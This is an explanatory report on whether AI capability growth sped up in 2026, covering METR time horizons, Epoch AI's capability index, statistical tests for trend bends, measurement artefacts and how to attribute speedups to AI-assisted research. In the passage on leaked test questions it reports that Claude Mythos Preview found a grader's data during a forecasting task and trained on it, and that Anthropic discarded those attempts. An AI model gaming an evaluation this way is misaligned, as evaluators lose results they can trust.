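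The November update includes some work of that kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require the kind of judgement that researchers use to decide what to study and whether an argument is sound. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

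Zero useful evaluations doesn't show how far the models were from success. A design with one fatal flaw and a hopeless design both count as failures, so models could improve a lot before the number changed. It would also help to know how often METR's staff find a human colleague's proposal useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, so weak judgement today doesn't mean that judgement has stopped improving.

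Epoch AI also gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to test whether they could automate jobs at Epoch. Mantell and Stewart summarised the result as "not yet".

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work in which the time people needed to answer questions about videos was only weakly related to whether AI could answer them. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If AI is more likely to succeed at many two-hour tasks than at ten-minute ones, the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success is a very poor measure of AI capability.

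### Are the units equal?

Some critics object that no scale of AI capability has equal units in the way a ruler does. Higher scores may reliably indicate better models, but equal increases in score need not be equal improvements. A claim that models are improving "twice as fast" could then depend on the choice of scale.

This example uses five invented models, released a year apart. Their capability rises by one unit a year on an ECI-style scale, and each unit multiplies the time horizon by four. All five take a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1.

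| Year | Capability | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 4 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 88% | 16 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 95% | 64 hours |

Progress is a straight line on a graph of capability. The benchmark score rises by 23 percentage points in each of the first two years, then by 15 and 7, so progress seems to be slowing down. Progress speeds up when measured by the horizon in hours, which grows by 45 minutes in the first year and by 48 hours in the last, more than in all the previous years combined. The horizon is also a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

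The two real scales are related in much the same way. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year on their scale, which corresponds to the time horizon becoming about 7.6 times as long each year. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on one graph and an exponential curve on the other.

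Neither hours nor capability units are the single correct scale. Hours are a natural unit for a manager who wants to know how large a job an agent can take on. But they imply that the fourth year in the table brought more progress than everything before it, which few people would say. Capability units avoid that conclusion, but they assume a logistic curve for every benchmark. Under that assumption, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

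Nguyen and Fithian found that even on METR's logarithmic scale, equal steps are not equally difficult for AI. They reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If capability grew steadily, horizons would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

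Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, their rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's published trend (R² = 0.996). They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or steeply with human time over another range of longer tasks, which METR's usual method would not detect. They recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever the set of tasks changes, as it now has.

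Some comparisons remain valid even if a scale's units are unequal. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models or the dates when they reached a given score, so we can still say that one company reached a level six months after another, or that a model reached a predicted level ten months early. We can also compare two companies' speeds over the same part of the scale. If one takes six months to go from 150 to 160 on the ECI and the other takes a year, the first is twice as fast over that range, however much capability those ten points represent.

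A sudden change of pace also looks much the same on either scale. Suppose the model with a four-hour horizon in the table is gaining 0.01 units of capability every few days, which adds about 3.4 minutes to its horizon. If the gain abruptly doubles to 0.02 units, the horizon grows by about 6.7 minutes in the same time. The pace doubles on both scales because a unit of capability adds practically the same number of minutes just before and just after the change.

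A faster rise in a capability index is evidence of acceleration only if the scale doesn't change at the same time. If evaluators add coding benchmarks just as companies release models that are especially good at coding, the index will give more weight to those models' strengths, and steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration. The ECI and the time horizon could both have this fault, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics.

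Comparing this year's pace with the pace two years ago is riskier because the best models are now on a different part of the scale. If a point on the ECI represented half as much improvement at 165 as at 135, steady progress would appear to have doubled in speed.

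## How to test whether capability growth has sped up

Testing whether growth has sped up means comparing how many points models gained per year before some date with how many they have gained per year since. The second rate is usually estimated from only a handful of models, so it is much less certain than a line on a chart makes it look.

### How much data a bend needs

When an analyst fits a straight line to scores over time, the standard error of its slope is:

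SE = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here s is the scatter (the typical distance of a score from the line), tᵢ is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. Less scatter, more models and a longer period all reduce the error.

Take an invented index on which models have long gained 15 points a year, with a scatter of 3 points. If the pace changes, the new slope has these errors:

| Evenly spaced releases | Period | Standard error, points a year |
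|---|---|---|
| 4 | Six months | 8.0 |
| 8 | Six months | 6.5 |
| 4 | One year | 4.0 |
| 8 | One year | 3.2 |

Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. With four releases over six months, a typical 95% range for the new slope is 14 to 46, which still includes the old pace. With eight releases over a year, the range is 24 to 36, which excludes it. Waiting longer reduces the error more than adding releases does, since doubling the period halves the error, while doubling the number of releases within six months cuts it by only a fifth.

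Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which on this index would mean 18 points a year instead of 15. At eight releases a year, the standard error would take about 21 months to fall to half of that difference. This is optimistic, because it treats the old slope and the scatter as known. If the analyst must estimate the scatter from the same four releases, the six-month range more than doubles in width.

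Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) each set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. A line fitted to all thirteen scores rises by 14 points a year, with a scatter of only about 1.2 points. A line fitted to the last five, from December 2025 on, rises by about 17 points a year, with a standard error of about 3. This estimate is compatible both with no change in the growth rate and with growth more than 50% faster.

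The formula also assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, but for real releases they aren't. Companies often release several models built on the same pretrained network. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unreleased models on a chart of Anthropic's progress each had the same date as a public one and scored within two points of it, and took each pair to be versions of one model. If the eight invented releases came in four such pairs, with the same error for both models in a pair, the standard error over a year would be 4.5 instead of 3.2. The models are also all scored on many of the same benchmarks, so one faulty benchmark can shift a run of recent scores in the same direction.

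A list of record-setting models also looks smoother than the underlying scores, because its points can't fall. The list leaves out models that missed the record through bad luck and includes lucky ones, which raise the score that later models must beat. This probably explains part of the small scatter of 1.2 points.

### Epoch AI's test on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful public attempt to look for a bend. It used four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves:

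| Curve | Score y at time t | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two joined lines | At most one bend |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
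| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, whether or not anything changed. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the errors in its predictions after that date. It then added one more observation and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window validation. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

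To check that the result didn't depend on which models were included, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on every day, and the fourth drew straight lines between successive records, so that a burst of releases would not count for more than a quiet period. Epoch AI also removed small pieces of data to see whether a different curve would fit best.

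Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration under all four ways of preparing the data. Across these measures, treating reasoning models separately from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's later data also show faster improvement for reasoning models, whose record scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

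The best description is therefore a jump followed by a steeper straight line that doesn't steepen further. But on each individual measure, several of the rising curves did nearly as well, so the study can't rule out a pace that keeps growing. The bend it found also dates from 2024, and in April there would have been almost no data to show a second bend in 2026.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its scores best. The acceleration may be real but confined to the kinds of work companies train for. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Alternatively, there may be too little data to detect an acceleration. The benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the old slope is very uncertain and a doubling of it could easily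 go unnoticed. Scores for more of the older models would help to decide between these explanations, as would a second benchmark that has a longer history and that training has also not focused on.

### False bends and how to expose them

Steady progress can look like acceleration in several ways, and most of them leave a recognisable pattern.

More frequent releases temporarily raise measured growth. If luck moves each score by about 3 points, the higher score of two equally able models is 1.7 points too high on average, and the highest of eight is 4.3 points too high. A company that goes from two releases per half-year to eight therefore gains 2.6 points, or two months of progress on the invented index, without doing better research. Frequent releases also shorten the wait between finishing a model and publishing its score. If that wait falls from six months to two over the course of a year,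 the chart shows sixteen months of progress in twelve. Both effects stop once the new schedule settles. Epoch AI's interpolation removes the extra weight of busy periods but not the effects of luck or the shorter wait. An analyst could remove both by comparing equal numbers of models per period and plotting each at the date its training ended.

Choosing a break date after looking at the chart makes it easier to mistake random variation for a real change in the trend. If someone tests ten possible dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40% if the tests were independent. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, though still well above 5%. Researchers can address this by naming the date in advance or by publishing the result for every plausible date.

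Estimates of when the 2024 acceleration began differ. An earlier fit by Epoch AI put the ECI's bend in April 2024, with a 90% increase in pace, and the bend in METR's time horizon in October 2024, with a 40% increase. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The estimated size of the acceleration also depends on where the baseline starts. In Epoch AI's list, the best score for a non-reasoning model rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and then by 11 points in the year from February 2024. Starting the baseline in February 2024 raises its slope from 6 points a year to about 11, which reduces the acceleration to 14 points a year from 2.3-fold to 1.3-fold. Some of the speed-up usually credited to reasoning models may therefore have begun before they came out, or may just reflect how far above the trend GPT-4 was when it was released.

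An unusually large model causes a one-time jump in scores, after which they should rise at the old rate. The simplest check is to refit the line without that model. Anthropic's record-setting models on Epoch AI's list, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, have a fitted slope of about 18 points a year. Without Fable 5, which belongs to a different model family, the slope is about 14. Comparing models of similar size or price is a better test, if companies release enough of them.

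When training aims at the benchmarks, scores jump on tasks that resemble the training and barely move elsewhere. WeirdML V2 may be an example. Testing on tasks that companies had no reason to practise, including ordinary work, can reveal this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

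METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks showed that a large gap in level is little evidence about the pace of growth. The slow growth inside OpenAI is more relevant, though the mix of tasks its researchers give to agents may have changed over those months. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to convert index points into hours of real research, but it is weaker evidence that progress has not sped up.

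Leaks inflate scores on old, published test questions but not on new ones of the same kind. The inflation tends to grow over time because newer models learn from more recent web pages, which contain more of the questions and answers. A tester can reword the questions and see whether scores drop. On one benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on the reworked ones, so memorised answers don't explain that result. Models can also find the answers during a test. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader was using and trained its own forecasting model on it. Anthropic checked the transcripts for cheating and discarded those attempts.

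A change in the test set-up can raise or lower the scores of every model tested after it. When Anthropic was preparing its results for Mythos Preview, it discovered a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text even when they could handle a million. It re-ran Opus 4.6 without the limit before comparing the two. If it had removed the limit only for Mythos Preview, the effect of the fix would have been counted as progress. Extra computing power during the test can also be mistaken for progress. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and its more expensive Pro version scores 161.7. That difference equals two and a half months of progress at the usual pace, so a chart that switches from standard to Pro versions will show a jump.

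The last artefact comes from plotting a company's internal models alongside its earlier public ones. Suppose public models appear every six months, each 7.5 points better than the one before, and each is ready inside the company three months before its release. If the chart dates the newest model by when it was ready internally and the older ones by their release, the last 7.5-point gain seems to take three months instead of six, so the pace appears to double purely because of the dates. This artefact shows up as a bend exactly where the unreleased models begin. Dating every model by the same event, or redrawing the chart with only public models, tests for it. This matters for METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which according to the website Globaia is higher than Anthropic's own figure mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. The estimate may still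 be right, because a recent acceleration would also show up first in newer models.

A chart of the best model from any company can also overstate how much progress has sped up, because it combines speedups from different companies. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist split the industry's record by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024). The 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models, whose slope roughly doubled. Anthropic's slope did the same, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once and led the industry afterward, so someone looking only at the combined record might conclude that the pace of AI progress had quadrupled, when each company's had only roughly doubled.

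### What one model could show

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, started the first serious public argument about whether capability growth had sped up in 2026. It came two months after Opus 4.6, but its gain on the AECI, Anthropic's own index, looked like about six months of progress.

Anthropic measured the change by fitting two joined lines to its record-setting models and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio came from a break at Opus 4.5, where the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, gave the highest ratio, with the pace rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

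The higher ratio depends on two models released two months apart. With a scatter of 3 points, the slope between them has a standard error of about 25 points a year. An estimate of 67 points a year is therefore barely distinguishable from the old pace and too imprecise to show whether the new pace was 30 or 100. Reporting three dates rather than one was good practice, and the width of the range was the most informative part of the result.

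Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held, and recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The error bars came from 100 recalculations, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. They reflect uncertainty about which benchmarks were in the set, but not the chance that this one training run went unusually well. They also don't correct for a bias in the whole set, most of which is internal. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty and noted that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely on the index.

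Outsiders who converted the score to Epoch AI's scale got about 161, which was close to the trend for the whole industry. Todd thought the two indexes differed because Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agent tasks, which he considered more relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development. But the conversion wasn't an independent test, because it started from Anthropic's own scores. Todd also reports that 161 was probably too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a mistake multiplies the early and late slopes by the same factor, so it distorts only comparisons with other companies' models, not the ratio between the slopes.

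Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend line but near the industry's, as would be expected if Anthropic were catching up. Opus 4.5 had been about three points behind the best model when it came out. A company closing such a gap improves faster than usual for a while, then slows to the industry's pace. The Mythos Preview result alone couldn't rule out this explanation, or a one-off jump from a bigger training run. Todd pointed out that the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large.

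One model's score could show that it beat the old trend, but not whether later models would improve faster. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the old pace then resumed, a comparable model six months later should have scored about 7 points more. If the pace had doubled, the gain should have been about 14. With a scatter of 3 points in each score, the difference between two models has an error of about 4 points, so one successor's score would have been only weak evidence for either explanation.

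The next Claude models did not settle whether capability growth had sped up. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was 1 point above the old AECI trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic stated that Opus 4.8 also did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Both models belonged to the cheaper Opus family, so they showed that the jump had not spread to smaller models, but not how fast the largest ones were improving, though some readers took the results as a return to normal. Anthropic's slope calculation included neither model because neither set a record.

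Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases from any company beat the trend on the ECI, and they did, slightly. A line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5 in June. Epoch AI scored them at 161.7 and 162.5. Predictions from that line would normally miss by about 1.3 points, so only the GPT-5.5 Pro result is a little surprising. Together, the two results are weak evidence of a faster pace across the industry, amounting to one or two months of progress.

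By November, with more internal models to plot, the case for a real change at Anthropic was stronger. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, including with only Opus models and without trend lines. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump. But a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well, and it is a more modest claim than a doubling. Choosing between these two descriptions will require several more models at least as large as Mythos Preview.

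### OpenAI's index and its loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI began reporting its own capability index, the OpenAI ECI. The company's second report on research acceleration includes it as one of three measures of output, along with changed lines of code and the number of experiments. Only the index measures how good the resulting models are. With an index from a second company, researchers can check whether capability growth speeds up at both companies at the same time. The scores themselves can be compared only if both companies used the same benchmarks and settings.

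That month, OpenAI also published a different measure, the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Unlike benchmark scores, it doesn't saturate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to the figures. On that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

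A ratio that large depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Dividing by a slope near zero makes nearly any later improvement look enormous. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed as the default explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years of delayed improvements at once. If so, loss would fall steeply for a few months and then return to a slower decline.

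The measurements may also be unreliable. All the scores come from one small set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects loss unless someone corrects for it. But that change came in 2024, so it can't by itself have caused a bend in 2026.

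Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. That difference in scores represents more than a year's worth of progress on a capability index.

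In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. The trend in OpenAI's loss bent sharply, but according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ECI and the MCI, an index from METR's November update, did not. Epoch AI's public scores for OpenAI also show how easily a short window could have suggested a speed-up. From 5 February to 23 April, OpenAI's best score rose by 5.5 points, a rate of 26 a year and nearly double the usual pace. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed to beat that score in July. Over the five months to that release, the rate was 13 points a year, slightly below the trend.

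METR offered a possible explanation in a 5 December research note, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Models may differ in how well they use additional tokens while working on a problem. A model could then predict text much better without gaining as much on tests where it can reason at length. If so, the two measures track different abilities and both could be accurate. OpenAI could test this by scoring its older and newer models on the same benchmarks under several output length limits and checking whether the bend appears when the limit is tight.

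## How to separate AI's contribution from other causes

A real acceleration in AI capabilities could have causes other than AI-assisted research. While AI agents were taking over coding, the leading companies also bought more chips, hired more people, changed how they train models and let models work longer on each answer. Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern in the data.

| Cause | When progress speeds up | What improves | How long the gain lasts |
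|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth of training compute | When a bigger training run finishes | Nearly everything, including text prediction | While compute keeps growing at the faster rate |
| More staff | Gradually, some months after hiring | Whatever the new people work on | While hiring keeps up with the rising difficulty of research |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks | When each company scales it up | Mathematics, coding and other checkable work | Until this training takes up much of the compute |
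| More compute per answer | At once, even for an existing model | Problems that take many steps | While users pay, at a rising price for each further gain |
| AI-assisted research | After staff get better agents | Whatever researchers aim at, including efficiency | While agents keep improving |

### The rival causes

Training compute has grown for years, so its usual growth is already part of the earlier trend in capability. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a company that triples its training compute every year gets a steady rise in capability. To double compute's contribution, the company would have to increase its training compute ninefold a year. Faster growth can continue for a while because, as Epoch AI points out, the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute, and Anthropic and OpenAI can still increase their share. Once they hold most of it,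 their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. But by Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of research through hiring alone would probably take more than 3.5 times the staff.

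The best evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause is the timing. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's similar speedup in late 2025 may be a later effect of the same change in training. Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model since February 2025, so this explanation depends on when the company scaled up the training, not when it first used it.

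If agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should also have sped up the rise in OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index a second time. Up to July 2026, the scores showed no lasting acceleration, which slightly favours nostalgebraist's explanation. However, OpenAI's agents only began to log more hours than its staff in about June, and models take months to develop, so July may have been too early to see an effect.

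A boost from scaling up reinforcement learning should also fade. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 5% of a company's training compute, and that amount grows tenfold a year while the total triples. Its share would reach 17% after one year and 56% after two, and its compute could then grow little faster than the total. If progress stays fast well after then, something else must be sustaining it.

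Dates can't separate the effects of changes that happened at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months of 2024. Evaluators can control for longer answers by giving old and new models the same limit on answer length. Reinforcement learning is harder to control for because it also teaches models to make good use of a long answer.

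### The same laboratory without AI

AI's contribution is the difference between how fast a laboratory's research moves with AI tools and how fast it would move without them. Nobody can observe the second speed, so anyone estimating the difference has to decide what else would change if the laboratory didn't have the tools.

Greenblatt defines labour uplift precisely in a post for Redwood Research. A fourfold uplift means that a company would be indifferent between keeping its present AI tools and losing all AI assistance but having technical employees who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings, without burning out. The company has the same chips in both cases, and Kwa likewise doesn't count increases in compute as uplift.

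Other uses of AI are harder to classify. Models grade answers and write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning counts as AI's contribution if the imagined laboratory loses those models too, but as a separate cause if it loses only the agents its researchers use. AI products also bring in revenue that pays for compute, as Todd notes. If that counted too, nearly everything could be attributed to AI, because a company with no AI would have nothing to sell. To measure research speedup, it makes sense to remove only the tools used in research and keep sales and computing power as they are.

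### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, which is METR's tentative judgement for Anthropic. The simplest method is to assume that the contributions of different causes add up. If the original pace was 1, AI added 0.8 and the other causes added 0.2, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 and the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2.

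Causes that speed up the same work often multiply, so a speedup is better divided among them on a logarithmic scale. Suppose research becomes twice as fast and 80% of the speedup is attributed to AI. Dividing the increase linearly gives a factor of 1.8 for AI and 1.2 for everything else, but these multiply to 2.16, which is too much. Dividing it logarithmically gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, for AI and 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for everything else, and these multiply to 2.

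No current measurement could distinguish 1.74 from 1.8. For larger accelerations, the choice matters much more, even if AI's share stays at 80%:

| Total acceleration | AI alone, additive | AI alone, logarithmic | Without AI, additive | Without AI, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.74 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 80 | 40 | 21 | 2.5 |

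The methods diverge as the pace rises because more of the gain depends on both causes acting together. With a doubled pace and logarithmic shares, AI alone adds 0.74 of the original pace, the other causes alone add 0.15, and the remaining 0.11 appears only when both are present. At a tenfold pace, this joint part is about a third of the gain, and anyone using additive shares has to assign it to one cause or the other.

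Anthropic's safety policy already depends on attribution. According to Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to compute or other inputs. If AI accounted for 80% of a doubling, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8 on its own. That would be enough if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI alone has to double the pace.

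Growth in research compute complicates the calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become several times as productive has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion, because untested ideas are worth little. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour then accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI's own share is 55% of that, or 44%, so if the pace doubled, AI alone multiplied it by only 1.36.

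Tadepalli infers this growth in research compute from the incentive, not from records of Anthropic's chips. A company that is short of chips, or needs them for customers, might add much less research compute. If research compute grew only 30% as much as he expects on a logarithmic scale, labour would account for 80% of the combined gain instead of 55%.

Whether to subtract the extra chips at all is also debatable. If Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers faster, it wouldn't have had them without AI tools, and AI's full effect would still be 80%. The 44% is AI's effect with research compute held fixed. That number is more useful for a government considering limits on research compute, a policy Tadepalli thinks his result supports.

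### Better models from the same compute

Research produces better methods, so their rate of improvement is a more direct sign of faster research than a capability score. Gundlach and colleagues measure this improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". If an old training method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 250, the gain is 4.

Ho and colleagues looked for such gains among published models in two ways. They found models that matched an earlier capability with less training compute than any previous model, and calculated how fast the required compute fell. They also compared models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference level, and calculated how much more capable the best ones became each year. Both methods largely remove the effect of bigger training runs.

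Estimates of past progress vary a lot. The totals below, which Gundlach and colleagues report or cite, are converted to average yearly gains.

| What the estimate covers | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| The same, with a possible correction for bias | About 2,200-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Language models trained with little compute, 2012–2023 | Less than 100-fold | At most 1.5-fold |
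| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |

Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to their progress. Combining separately measured improvements is also unreliable. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time, the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms.

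Measured efficiency can rise even when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a new design is ten times as efficient as an old one at a certain scale, and twenty times as efficient with four times the compute. A company using the new design will double its efficiency relative to the old one just by quadrupling its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that progress can look exponential against one reference method and be zero against another. Analysts looking for a research speedup therefore need to hold the compute level and the reference method constant.

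Every three months, a company could save its complete training recipe, including the data and the reinforcement learning, and train small models with each saved recipe on the same budget. If methods normally become 2.5 times as efficient in a year, research at twice the speed should make them 2.5², or about 6.3, times as efficient in that time. Because some improvements depend on scale, the company should repeat the test at a few model sizes. Outsiders would struggle to do the same, because companies seldom disclose how much compute went into a model.

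Such a test would show whether research had sped up. It couldn't show why, since extra staff and extra experiments also improve methods.

Some measures combine improvements in methods with growth in computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as a tripling of the pace at which "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is roughly physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year and training compute grows 4.1-fold, a rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Tripling that pace would fit three years of growth into one, an increase of about a thousandfold. If training compute grew no faster than before, methods would have to improve about six times as fast as usual to make up the difference. METR saw signs that some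 of its forecasters had interpreted the definitions differently.

### Withholding a model and comparing companies

A laboratory could best isolate AI's contribution by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen teams. Randomising teams instead of individual researchers would reduce code sharing between people with and without the model. If managers also assigned the work, nobody could hold back tasks the way developers did in the later trial by METR (2026).

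Each team would need its own fixed allocation of chips. If teams shared one queue, those with the better model would launch more experiments and make everyone else wait longer. Part of their lead would then come from slowing down the comparison group, and the trial would overstate the gain to the company as a whole.

A company has few teams, and their results vary a lot. Suppose ten teams have the new model and ten don't, and a team's output over a few months typically differs from the average by 40%. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 18 percentage points, so a real gain of 20% could easily be mistaken for chance. A better design has every team spend one period with the model and one without, in random order, so that lasting differences between teams cancel out. If a team's output typically varies by 20% between periods, the standard error with twenty teams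 falls to about 6 points. The result would still measure only the gain over the previous model, and ideas found during one period could help a team in the next.

Outsiders can instead compare how the pace of research changed at a company with a strong internal model and at one without. The difference between the two changes excludes causes that affect the whole industry equally. Mythos Preview offered a chance to do this, because Anthropic's staff could use it while the public could not. But Epoch AI notes that companies with less compute can copy leaders' innovations or train on the output of leaders' models. If AI speeds up research at the leader, its rivals may speed up too, and the comparison would then understate AI's effect. It will overstate the effect if the company with the better model also gained more chips or better staff.

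For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the advances it could identify and attributed those advances to human research, done without significant help from the models of the time. Interviews are a good way to find out who had an idea, but they are less good at detecting help spread over hundreds of small tasks, such as an agent fixing bugs that would otherwise have kept the researcher from testing the idea that month.

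### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

An accidental interruption could serve as an experiment if it took away researchers' agents and changed nothing else. A short one would still be hard to interpret, because code that agents had already written would keep some experiments going, while people out of practice at working without agents would be slower than if they had never had them.

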